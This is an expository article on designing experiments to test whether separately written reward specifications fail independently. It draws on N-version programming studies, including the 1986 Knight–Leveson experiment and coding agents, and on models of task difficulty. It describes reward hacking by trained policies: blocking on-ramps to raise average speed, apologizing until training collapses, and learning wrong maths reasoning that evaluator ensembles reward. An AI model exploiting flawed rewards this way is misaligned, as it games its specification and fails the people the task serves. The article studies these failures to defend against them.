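# Experimental designs for measuring independence between reward specifications

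## What independence between reward specifications means

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system to earn higher scores. The rule that produces the scores is a reward specification. It can be a handwritten function, a model trained on human judgements, a rubric and the model that grades with it, or a suite of tests. Whoever writes it (a person, a team or an AI model) is the specifier. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Specifiers rarely write down everything they want, so a policy can score well and still fail the intended task. A behaviour that scores well but fails the task is an exploit, and researchers usually call the phenomenon reward hacking.

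Several specifiers can each write a reward for the same task, so that when the rewards are combined, one may cover what another leaves out. How much combining them helps depends on whether the rewards fail on the same cases. Two rewards are statistically independent if learning that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has.

### From an intention to a policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The engineer wants to shorten everyone's commute and chooses average vehicle speed as the reward. This is reasonable because, among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the policy an optimizer finds for maximizing average speed uses the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps. Average speed goes up because highway traffic flows freely, while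 the cars on the ramps never move again. On the intended objective, where higher is better, a model of human driving scores −2,280, the speed-maximizing policy scores −57,380, and a policy trained directly on the intended objective scores −930.

The engineer introduced the error when turning the intention into a formula, because average speed leaves out how long any one car waits. The error did no harm until the optimizer searched for high scores. A new environment can also expose an omission. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and who never thinks of lava. The training environment contains no lava, so every possible weight on lava produces the same behaviour there, and watching the robot in training cannot reveal the omission. If a new environment does contain lava, a robot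 that maximizes the written reward may drive through it.

Suppose a second traffic engineer writes a reward that penalizes braking on the highway. Blocking the ramps stops cars from merging, which reduces braking, so the same exploit scores well again. A third engineer penalizes the longest wait of any single car. That reward may have other faults, but a blocked ramp scores terribly under it. Only the third reward protects against this exploit when combined with the first.

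### What methods for combining rewards assume

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let a designer write a separate reward for each training environment, instead of struggling to find one that works in all of them. They call this independent reward design. It builds on the inverse reward design of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a written reward is only evidence about the true one: a designer is more likely to write a given reward the better the behaviour it produces in the environment the designer was thinking about. To merge the evidence from N rewards θ₁ to θ_N, written for environments M₁ to M_N, Ratner and colleagues multiply:

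P(θ | θ₁, …, θ_N) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(θ_N | θ, M_N)

Here θ is a candidate for the true reward. The multiplication is valid only if the written rewards are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true reward is fixed, the mistakes in one carry no information about the mistakes in another. Suppose each of two written rewards, taken alone, gives odds of 9 to 1 that the designer wants the robot to keep clear of a vase. Multiplying them gives 81 to 1, but if the second reward only repeats the thinking behind the first, the correct odds are still 9 to 1.

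In user studies on grid worlds (30 participants) and a simulated robot arm (60), the method reduced design time by 51.4% on average. It reduced regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward, by 69.8% on held-out environments. The method makes reward design easier, but one person writes all the rewards. If that person tends to forget about vases, the method treats each new reward as further evidence that vases don't matter. The studies measured time, regret and ease of use, and participants saw the desired trajectory before they started, which removed one likely source of repeated error, misunderstanding the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer implicitly treats errors as independent and identically distributed, and they leave systematic bias to future work.

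Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, start from two conflicting rewards, each a list of weights on features of the world. One error model they consider is independent per-feature corruption, in which any weight may be wrong, and whether it is wrong in one reward doesn't affect the chance that it is wrong in the other. If each weight has a 10% chance of being wrong, both weights on a given feature are wrong 1% of the time, and exactly one is wrong 18% of the time. So where the two rewards differ on a feature, one of them is right with a probability of about 95% or more. It therefore makes sense to consider every reward that takes each weight from one list or the other.

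A toy kitchen example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues shows why independence matters. One reward gives 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other gives 3 for toast and none for cake, and both give 1 for pasta. Under independent corruption, both 3s might be errors, which would make pasta the right dish, so the robot should not use the flour until it knows more. A method that trusts what the two rewards have in common would have the robot start on the dough, because optimizing either reward leads to cake or toast, but this rules out pasta. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that trusting agreement goes wrong when both rewards favour the same undesirable behaviour. Independent corruption makes that case rare by assumption, but whether it is rare among real specifiers is an empirical question.

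Averaging many rewards relies on a similar assumption. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy optimized on the average of n rewards approaches the result of optimizing the true reward, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the rewards are independent draws from one distribution and are correct on average. If every traffic engineer forgets the on-ramps, averaging their rewards won't correct the omission.

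Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging judges. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average pairwise correlation ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above about 3.3.

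### Counting joint failures

Let A be the event that the first reward fails on a randomly chosen case, and B the event that the second one does. The two are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Take 1,000 tasks and two rewards that each fail on 100 of them. Independence predicts that both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 tasks, which fixes the rest of the table:

| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
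|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| A succeeds | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A task on which both fail is a coincident failure. Dividing the observed number of coincident failures by the number that independence predicts gives the overlap ratio. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two yes/no records. If a is the number of tasks on which both rewards fail, b and c the numbers on which only A or only B fails, and d the number on which neither does, then

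φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With 40 coincident failures the four cells are 40, 60, 60 and 840, and φ = (33,600 − 3,600) / 90,000 = 0.33.

| Coincident failures | Overlap ratio | Phi | Share of A's failures on which B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 40 | 4 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0% |

The last column is the relevant one for combining rewards. With 40 coincident failures, the second reward is still right on most of the tasks where the first is wrong, even though the two fail together four times as often as they would by chance.

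Both statistics need to be read alongside the failure rates. The overlap ratio cannot exceed 10 in this example, but it could reach 100 if each reward failed on only 10 of 1,000 tasks. Phi can reach 1 only when the two rewards fail equally often. If A fails on 100 tasks and B fails on just 20 of those tasks, phi is 0.43, even though B never fails alone. The number of coincident failures also varies by chance. If the rewards are independent and each fails on 100 tasks, that number has a standard deviation of nearly 3, so a count of 13 would not be unusual.

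With three or more rewards, checking every pair is not enough to establish independence. Suppose three rewards each fail on 100 of 1,000 tasks, all three fail together on the same 10, and no other failures overlap. Each pair then fails together on 10 tasks, exactly as independence predicts, and has a phi of 0. But all three also fail together on those 10 tasks, when independence predicts only one such task. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models in a group fail at once.

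### What to count

The formula works for any kind of case, and the choice of case changes what the answer means.

If the unit is a task, each road layout in the traffic example is one row in the data, and a reward fails on a layout if the policy trained on that reward fails the intended task there. This is close to what a user of the rewards wants to know, but it takes a lot of training and doesn't show how each policy failed. Two rewards can fail on the same layout through different exploits, for example if only one of the policies blocks ramps, and a combined reward might rule out both exploits.

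A trajectory is a record of one run, and a reward fails on a trajectory when it gives a bad run a high score. Scoring recorded runs takes little compute because it requires no training. But treating each run as separate evidence can overstate the number of distinct failures, because ten thousand runs of the ramp-blocking policy amount to one discovery. Counting policies instead of runs avoids this problem. The researcher trains a policy on each reward and scores it under all the others, which gives a cross-scoring matrix but far fewer data points.

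Counting exploits is the natural way to assess whether two specifiers made the same mistake. If ramp-blocking accounts for all 40 coincident failures in the table, the two rewards share one exploit, and fixing one omission might remove all 40 failures. The number of shared exploits depends on the rule for deciding when two behaviours are the same exploit, and on how thoroughly anyone searched for more.

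### Why rewards are harder to test than programs

Engineers have a well-understood way to estimate how often an ordinary program fails. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes it in terms of demands, the inputs a program has to handle. A program's failure probability is the chance that the next demand in real use makes it fail. Testers estimate this probability by drawing test cases in the proportions in which they occur in use. For a reactor's safety system, the test cases are plausible sequences of temperatures and pressures. Nothing in the reactor selects for sequences that the software handles badly.

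Training shifts a policy towards whichever behaviours the reward scores highest, including those it scores highest by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that accurate predictions on the data used to fit a reward model do not guarantee good results on the different data that an optimized policy generates. In one example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had come to overrate responses containing apologies, and the policy exploited this by apologizing repeatedly until training collapsed.

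Laidlaw and colleagues checked five environments, including the traffic simulator, a simulator of insulin dosing and a language model trained on human preferences. In all five, the written or learned reward correlated with the true one on ordinary behaviour, but optimizing it without restraint left the true reward lower than it had been at the start. All five rewards would therefore have scored fairly well on a test that used only ordinary behaviour. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, over all stochastic policies, raising a proxy reward is guaranteed never to lower the true reward only if the two are equivalent or one of them is constant.

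A reward with higher test accuracy can be less useful for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every model size, but when used as training rewards, they produced policies with lower peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and quality was measured by a learned model, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. It is still good evidence that test accuracy and usefulness in training are different properties.

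Two rewards can have a phi of 0 on ordinary behaviour and still share an exploit that only a determined search would find. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems using rewards from an ensemble of evaluator models. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept climbing, because the model had found patterns of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded.

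Comparing the evaluators' scores would not reliably have exposed this. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error common to all judges cannot be detected from their scores, because judges who all overrate a response by the same amount give the same scores as accurate judges rating a better response. Measuring independence therefore requires a searcher (an optimizer, model or person that looks for exploits) and an oracle (a way to decide, without relying on the rewards under test, whether a behaviour fails the intended task). *CriticHack* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for robot training, where a reward model could read the task and still miss which object the instruction named.

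### Separately written and independent

Reward specifications are "separately written" if the specifiers did not confer or see each other's work, but only counting failures can show whether they are "independent" in the sense of the formula above. Software engineers once hoped that writing programs separately would make their failures independent. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, explain why this was attractive. If three versions of a safety system each fail on one demand in a hundred, and fail independently, then all three fail together on one in a million. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, formally tested whether separately written versions fail independently and found that they did not.

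Developers who never meet can still make the same errors. They may have had the same education and used the same reference books, and a correction to the task description reaches all of them at once. Salako and Strigini explain that even perfect isolation would not be enough to make errors independent, since some cases are harder than others for everyone who attempts them. Two traffic engineers in different countries might both choose average speed as the measure to reward because road sensors record speed.

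Specifiers who confer can also produce rewards that fail together less often than independence predicts. Salako and Strigini discuss creating this negative dependence on purpose. Two engineers could attempt it by agreeing that one will concentrate on the highway and the other on the ramps. If each reward still failed on 100 of 1,000 tasks, but never on the same task, the overlap ratio would be 0 and phi would be −0.11.

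## Coincident failures among independently written programs

To improve reliability, engineers sometimes commission several programs for the same job, run them side by side and combine their outputs by vote, a method known as N-version programming. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the method's assumption that programs written separately also fail independently. Their design suits any group of specifiers and requires many people working from one description, a trusted way to recognize a failure, and a very large set of shared test cases.

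### The 1986 experiment

Students wrote 27 programs from a single requirements specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar reflections, evaluate 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of reflections fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decide whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment elsewhere had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson could correct it before using it.

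They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, but let them consult any reference books, since rival companies might well use the same ones. Students emailed their questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Each student also received 15 worked examples for debugging and a function for comparing decimal numbers, so that rounding differences would not look like failures.

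Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program because Knight and Leveson worried that a common set would filter out the same mistakes from all of them. All 27 programs then ran on the same million inputs. A twenty-eighth program, which had survived several million tests in the earlier experiment, supplied the right answers. Programs had to produce 241 yes/no results for each input, and a program failed on an input if any result differed from the reference program's or the run raised an error.

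The programs were reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst, version 22, failed on 9,656, just under 1%.

### What independence predicts for many programs

For 27 programs, the quantity of interest is the probability that at least two fail on the same input. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none of the N programs fails is

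P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

To get the probability that program i alone fails, replace the factor (1 − pᵢ) in this product with pᵢ. Adding up over all the programs gives the probability of exactly one failure:

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p_N/(1 − p_N)]

The rest is the probability of a coincident failure:

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

For three programs that each fail on 10% of inputs, P₀ is 72.9%, P₁ is 24.3% and P_more is 2.8%.

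Over n inputs, the number K of coincident failures has a binomial distribution with mean n × P_more, which is close to normal when n is large. The statistic

z = (K − n P_more) / √(n P_more (1 − P_more))

is then the distance between the observed and expected counts, in standard deviations. Knight and Leveson would reject independence if z exceeded 2.33, the 99% point of the normal distribution.

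The experiment recorded 1,255 coincident failures, which gave z = 100.51. This z value implies that about 126 were expected under independence, so the overlap ratio was about 10. The relative excess was larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

The z of 100 is used to test whether chance could explain the coincident failures, and it doesn't measure how dependent the programs are. When failures are rare, z is roughly (R − 1)√μ, where R is the overlap ratio and μ the expected count, so running four times as many inputs would double z even though the programs stayed the same. The overlap ratio better describes the size of the effect. The test also takes these 27 programs as given, so even a very large z doesn't show how much the result would vary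 with 27 different programmers.

### One pair in detail

Version 3, from Virginia, failed on 2,297 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. Independence predicts 2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 2 coincident failures. Knight and Leveson found 325, so the overlap ratio is about 150. The phi coefficient is much less dramatic:

φ = (325 × 997,092 − 1,972 × 611) / √(2,297 × 997,703 × 936 × 999,064) ≈ 0.22

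The overlap ratio and phi differ because they use different baselines. The overlap ratio is version 3's failure rate on the inputs where version 20 failed (35%) divided by its failure rate on all inputs (0.23%). When failures are rare, phi is close to the geometric mean of the proportions of each version's failures that the other shared. Version 3 shared 14% of its failures with version 20, and version 20 shared 35% of its failures with version 3, so phi is approximately √(0.14 × 0.35) = 0.22.

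Suppose half of the million inputs had been so easy that no program could get them wrong. Dropping them would halve the overlap ratio and leave phi almost unchanged. A large overlap ratio may therefore partly reflect how many easy test cases the experimenter included.

Version 3 is still a fairly useful backup for version 20, since it was right on 65% of the inputs where version 20 was wrong. Version 20 is useless as a backup for version 8, another Virginia program, because it failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed.

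Both pairs combine a Virginia program with an Irvine one. Knight and Leveson had considered whether shared failures arose because the programmers were classmates with similar training, but in their preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

### The controversy

The main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had developed N-version programming. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, objected that the experiment had not tested the method. He described N-version programming as a rigorous process with written rules for isolating teams and a protocol for every communication, and said Knight and Leveson had only measured "the quality of their casual programming process and their classroom programmers."

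In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method's published definition and used the same communication rules as UCLA. Some of their programmers were strangers living 3,000 miles apart. The UCLA programmers were students too, and experience had not obviously helped. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

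Avizienis and former students also cited a later UCLA study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that the study counted faults in the code but did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes, and voting fails whether or not the mistakes are identical. Knight and Leveson pointed to a NASA project with 20 programs from four universities, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. That project had used a process close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

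Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a voting system produces a wrong result only if its programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. The outcome was the same when they repeated the voting separately on each of the 241 results.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument in most of these exchanges, partly because their claim was narrow. They concluded that independence did not hold for one application. A stricter process might reduce the dependence without making that conclusion wrong.

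Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, argued that the launch task itself can make failures coincide. Many of its conditions ask whether any group of radar points passes some geometric test. If one group passes, the answer is yes, so a program that misjudges a different group still gets the right result. Such errors change the result only on inputs where no other group passes, and those inputs are the same for every program. If these inputs make up 10% of the total, programs whose internal errors are independent will have an overlap ratio of 10. Bishop estimated that this masking could produce ratios of about 10 to 100 in the launch task.

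Masking could therefore explain much of the pooled ratio of 10. It explains versions 8 and 20 less convincingly, because their overlap ratio is over 1,000. The NASA task left little room for masking, but Bishop reports that shared mistakes were common enough there that a vote among three programs still failed a quarter as often as a single program. Masking is one of several reasons some inputs can be harder for every program, so measuring how much of the overlap comes from shared misconceptions requires a model of difficulty.

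### Which faults survive an acceptance test

A program with failure rate p passes 200 random tests with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This probability is 82% for a program that fails on one input in a thousand, 14% for one as unreliable as version 22, and almost zero for one that fails on 5% of inputs. The failures in the main experiment therefore came from mistakes that affect few inputs.

Knight and Leveson suspected that testing might also increase the proportion of shared mistakes among those that remain. Compilers and ordinary tests are good at catching random slips, but a programmer with a common misconception may build it into the tests as well. Bishop describes a reactor experiment that fits this idea. Before acceptance testing, 12 of its 104 faults came from the specification. Afterwards, 10 of the remaining 18 did. All the programmers read the same specification, so its faults could easily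 be shared.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports more encouraging results. Testing 20 programs exposed 61 distinct faults, seven of which were shared. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing caught them easily. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, put 34 programs through about 1,200 acceptance tests and then ran them on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty never failed. One of the other four failed only twice, and the remaining three give these counts:

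| Pair | Expected coincident failures | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| Versions 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| Versions 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |

The pooled total is 57 coincident failures, close to the roughly 62 expected under independence, so the z test would not detect a problem. But versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as expected, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together. These departures cancelled in the total, which is a good reason to examine pairs as well.

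The number of shared mistakes that remain also depends on whether the programs face the same acceptance test. Suppose two programs share a mistake that a set of 200 random cases misses 82% of the time. The mistake survives in both programs with probability 82% if they face the same set, but only 67% if they face separate sets, because both sets must then miss it. The separate tests in the 1986 experiment would therefore have left fewer shared mistakes, on average, than a common test. Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, derives a more general result that, under certain assumptions, a common test set leaves the proportion of shared faults unchanged and different test strategies are likely to reduce it.

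Testing programs by comparing them with each other is riskier. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, expect this to improve the individual programs but make them less diverse. Comparison exposes mistakes that only one program makes but misses mistakes common to both.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI systems that write and run code. They requested one program from each of 69 configurations, using five coding tools, 23 underlying models (including versions of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen) and three languages (Python, Rust and Pascal). Forty-eight configurations passed their 200 acceptance tests. Of the 21 rejected, 12 failed to deliver the required program, five delivered one that crashed and four gave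 wrong answers, so the tests mostly removed programs that didn't work at all. The agents had no chance to fix a rejected program (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*).

On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. There were 429 coincident failures against 115.36 expected, which gives z = 29.20.

| Programs | Number | Expected | Observed | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
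| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 | 3.7 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 17.5 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 85 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 155 |

The observed count is 419 in every language, so the differences in the last column come only from the expected count and don't show that Pascal programs are far more alike than Python programs. The published figures fit a pattern in which 18 programs (five in Python, eight in Rust and five in Pascal) all fail on the same 419 inputs, and two others both fail on ten more. Shape of Code's recount gives slightly different totals by language, between 424 and 426, and supports the same conclusion.

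The failures on the 419 inputs come from a mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie nearly in a line, the circle through them is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are difficult or ambiguous. The circle condition seems difficult rather than ambiguous, since the phrase "fits inside a circle" doesn't suggest that the points must lie on its edge.

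Changing the tool or the language made only a modest difference. Ron and colleagues computed phi for every pair in which both programs failed at least once. Phi was exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on identical inputs, for 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%), 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%), and 81 of 146 pairs in different languages (55%). These pairs all come from 21 programs, so the difference is weak evidence of a real effect.

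The comparison also leaves out programs that never fail, which are the ones a user would most like to have, because phi is undefined for them. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so the comparison of tools excludes them all, even though a Codex program would be right on every input where any of the faulty programs was wrong.

### How one bad program distorts the total

One Python program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than the other 47 programs combined. The expected number of coincident failures depends on products of failure rates, so removing this program lowers it from 115 to about 31. The observed number stays at 429, because 17 other programs also fail on the 419 shared inputs. The overlap ratio therefore rises from 3.7 to nearly 14, and z rises from 29 to about 72.

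Adding an unreliable program can make a group look more independent. The 1986 data have this weakness, because version 22 accounts for about 90 of the 126 expected coincidences. An analyst can check for this by recomputing the ratio with each program left out in turn.

Ron and colleagues also tested voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, counting a group as failing when at least two of its members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement comes from outvoting the one bad program. When that program is excluded, the average falls only from 173 to 123.

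Voting does little against the circle mistake. A randomly chosen program has a 38% chance of making it (18 out of 48), and a randomly chosen group of three has a 31% chance of containing at least two programs that make it. If more than half of the programs had made the mistake, voting would have raised the chance of a wrong answer. Voting helped more in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, where no fault was so widespread. They reported an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about 18 times lower. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million.

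### Applying the design to rewards

Most parts of the protocol have a direct counterpart for reward specifications.

| 1986 experiment | Experiment on rewards |
|---|---|
| One requirements document | One description of the task, with no suggested formula |
| 27 programmers who did not confer | Specifiers who do not confer |
| A different acceptance test for each program | Different practice environments for each specifier |
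| Reference program | Oracle |
| A million shared inputs | Shared tasks that no specifier has seen |
| Any of 241 results is wrong | The trained policy fails the intended task |

Checking rewards for failures is harder than checking programs was in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They only needed to know whether each program met its requirements document, so they could use another program written from the same document as the reference. A reward can match its task description perfectly and still fail to capture what the designer intended, as average speed did in the traffic example. An oracle based on the same description might not detect that failure, and the rewards would then appear to share fewer failures than they do.

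Practice environments act as an acceptance test, because specifiers usually adjust a reward until the policy behaves well in them. This removes the obvious exploits. If every specifier uses the same few road layouts, none with an on-ramp, this debugging won't remove ramp-blocking from any of the rewards. Recording failures before and after debugging would show whether it removes shared exploits as readily as those found in only one reward.

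The analogy fails for the shared inputs. Knight and Leveson generated theirs to match what Boeing engineers considered realistic use, so a program with a rare fault seldom received an input that triggered it. Training, however, steers a policy towards a reward's mistakes. Suppose a reward gives its highest score to an exploit that makes up one in 10,000 of a policy's initial behaviours. The reward fails on 0.01% of randomly sampled behaviours, but an optimizer that samples 10,000 behaviours and keeps the one with the highest score picks the exploit 63% of the time. An overlap as small as the ten failures that two of the agents' programs shared could therefore matter if two rewards both scored the overlapping behaviours above all others.

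## Separating task difficulty from shared mistakes

A count of coincident failures mixes the effect of task difficulty with the effect of mistakes that particular specifiers share. For example, a road layout with several merging ramps is harder than a straight road because there are more ways to write a bad reward for it.

### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much overlap difficulty can produce on its own. Applied to rewards, their model defines the difficulty θ(x) of a task x as the probability that a randomly chosen specifier's reward fails on it. Suppose a researcher picks two specifiers separately at random and gives both of them task x. Each reward fails with probability θ(x), and neither pick affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over tasks gives

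P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the average failure rate squared, which is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if all tasks are equally difficult. So whenever difficulty varies, separately chosen specifiers fail together more often than independence predicts, even if they have never influenced each other.

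Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The effect is much larger when a few tasks are far harder than the rest. Suppose 90% of tasks have a difficulty of 0.01 and 10% have a difficulty of 0.5:

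| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected failures of each reward | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Expected coincident failures | 0.09 | 25 | 25.1 |

Each reward fails on 5.9% of tasks, so if failures were independent, we would expect both rewards to fail on about 3.5 of 1,000 tasks (0.059² × 1,000). The model gives 25.1, so the overlap ratio is about 7.2 and phi is 0.39. If the first reward fails on a task, the probability that the task is hard rises from 10% to 85%, so the probability that the second reward fails rises from 5.9% to 43%.

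Task difficulty also limits how much voting can reduce failures. A majority vote of three rewards fails when at least two of them fail, which would happen 1.0% of the time if their failures were independent. The actual rate is 5.0%, and adding more rewards barely lowers it, because a majority still fails on half of the hard tasks.

Difficulty here reflects failures from any cause. In the coding-agent experiment, 18 of 48 programs made the circle mistake, so the inputs that exposed it had an estimated difficulty of at least 0.375. That estimate would be the same whether the geometry was hard or the agents had all learned from the same bad example. Littlewood and colleagues point out that difficulty depends on how people develop the programs as well as on the inputs. A different population of specifiers could therefore find different tasks hard.

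The formula gives the average for many pairs of specifiers, and a particular pair can fall above or below it. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs might never fail together even if difficulty is constant, just as a fair coin can land heads twice in a row.

### Two kinds of specifier

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If specifiers of kind A have difficulty θ_A(x) and specifiers of kind B have difficulty θ_B(x), then one reward of each kind will fail together with probability

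E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If B's specifiers tend to do well on the tasks that A's find hard, the pair can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose A and B each find 10% of tasks hard, with the same difficulties as before. The result depends on how many of the hard tasks are the same:

| Share of A's hard tasks that B also finds hard | Coincident failures per 1,000 tasks | Overlap ratio |
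|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.1 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 0% | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Every reward in the table fails on 5.9% of tasks. The pair is independent when 10% of A's hard tasks are also hard for B, the same share as among all tasks. To do better than independence, B's specifiers must be better than usual at the tasks that A's specifiers find hard.

Littlewood and colleagues report that the two difficulty functions were positively correlated in data from the 1986 experiment and negatively correlated in a study of deliberately planted errors, though they call the second case rather contrived. They also warn that a very different method B can still be a bad choice, because if its rewards are unreliable enough, an A–B pair will fail together more often than an A–A pair.

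Bishop shows how negative dependence can arise. He switched individual faults on and off in versions of a reactor protection program written by different teams, and some pairs of faults never made two versions fail together. One fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so whenever one program was wrong, the other was right. A rough equivalent for rewards would be one that only overrates cautious driving and another that only overrates fast driving.

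### Marginal and conditional independence

Two rewards are marginally independent if they are independent over all tasks, and conditionally independent if they are independent among tasks of any given difficulty. Specifiers in the Eckhardt–Lee model are conditionally independent, but they are marginally independent only if all tasks are equally difficult.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) provide an extreme example in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 language models for rough numerical estimates and averaged the answers of teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. After they subtracted the average error for each question and run, the errors of two team members were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and 0.032). But the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question accounted for a median of 91% of the variance, so averaging 30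 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

Errors were more strongly correlated between two answers from the same model (0.91) than between single answers from two different models (0.59). Fortuna and Bertalanič say that the cause can't be determined from these correlations, since similar training text, features of the questions and errors in the answer key could all produce them.

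### Comparing tasks of similar difficulty

The simplest way to allow for difficulty is to compare the rewards only on tasks that are about equally hard:

1. Sort the tasks into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, without using the results of the two rewards under test.
2. In each stratum, multiply A's failures by B's failures and divide by the number of tasks. This gives the coincident failures expected if the rewards are independent within the stratum.
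3. Add up the expected and observed counts over all strata and compare the totals.

Take the 900 easy and 100 hard tasks again, and suppose that two rewards fail together on 34 of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones:

| | Tasks | A fails | B fails | Expected together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 9 | 9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 34 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 59 | 25.1 | 34 |

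The overlap ratio is 34 / 3.5 = 9.8 without strata and 34 / 25.1 = 1.36 with them. Most of the overlap comes from difficulty, but about nine more failures coincide than difficulty explains.

The Mantel–Haenszel test, which epidemiologists use for the same problem, checks whether chance could account for the excess. If A fails on f of the n tasks in a stratum and B fails on g, the number of coincident failures has variance

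f (n − f) g (n − g) / (n² (n − 1))

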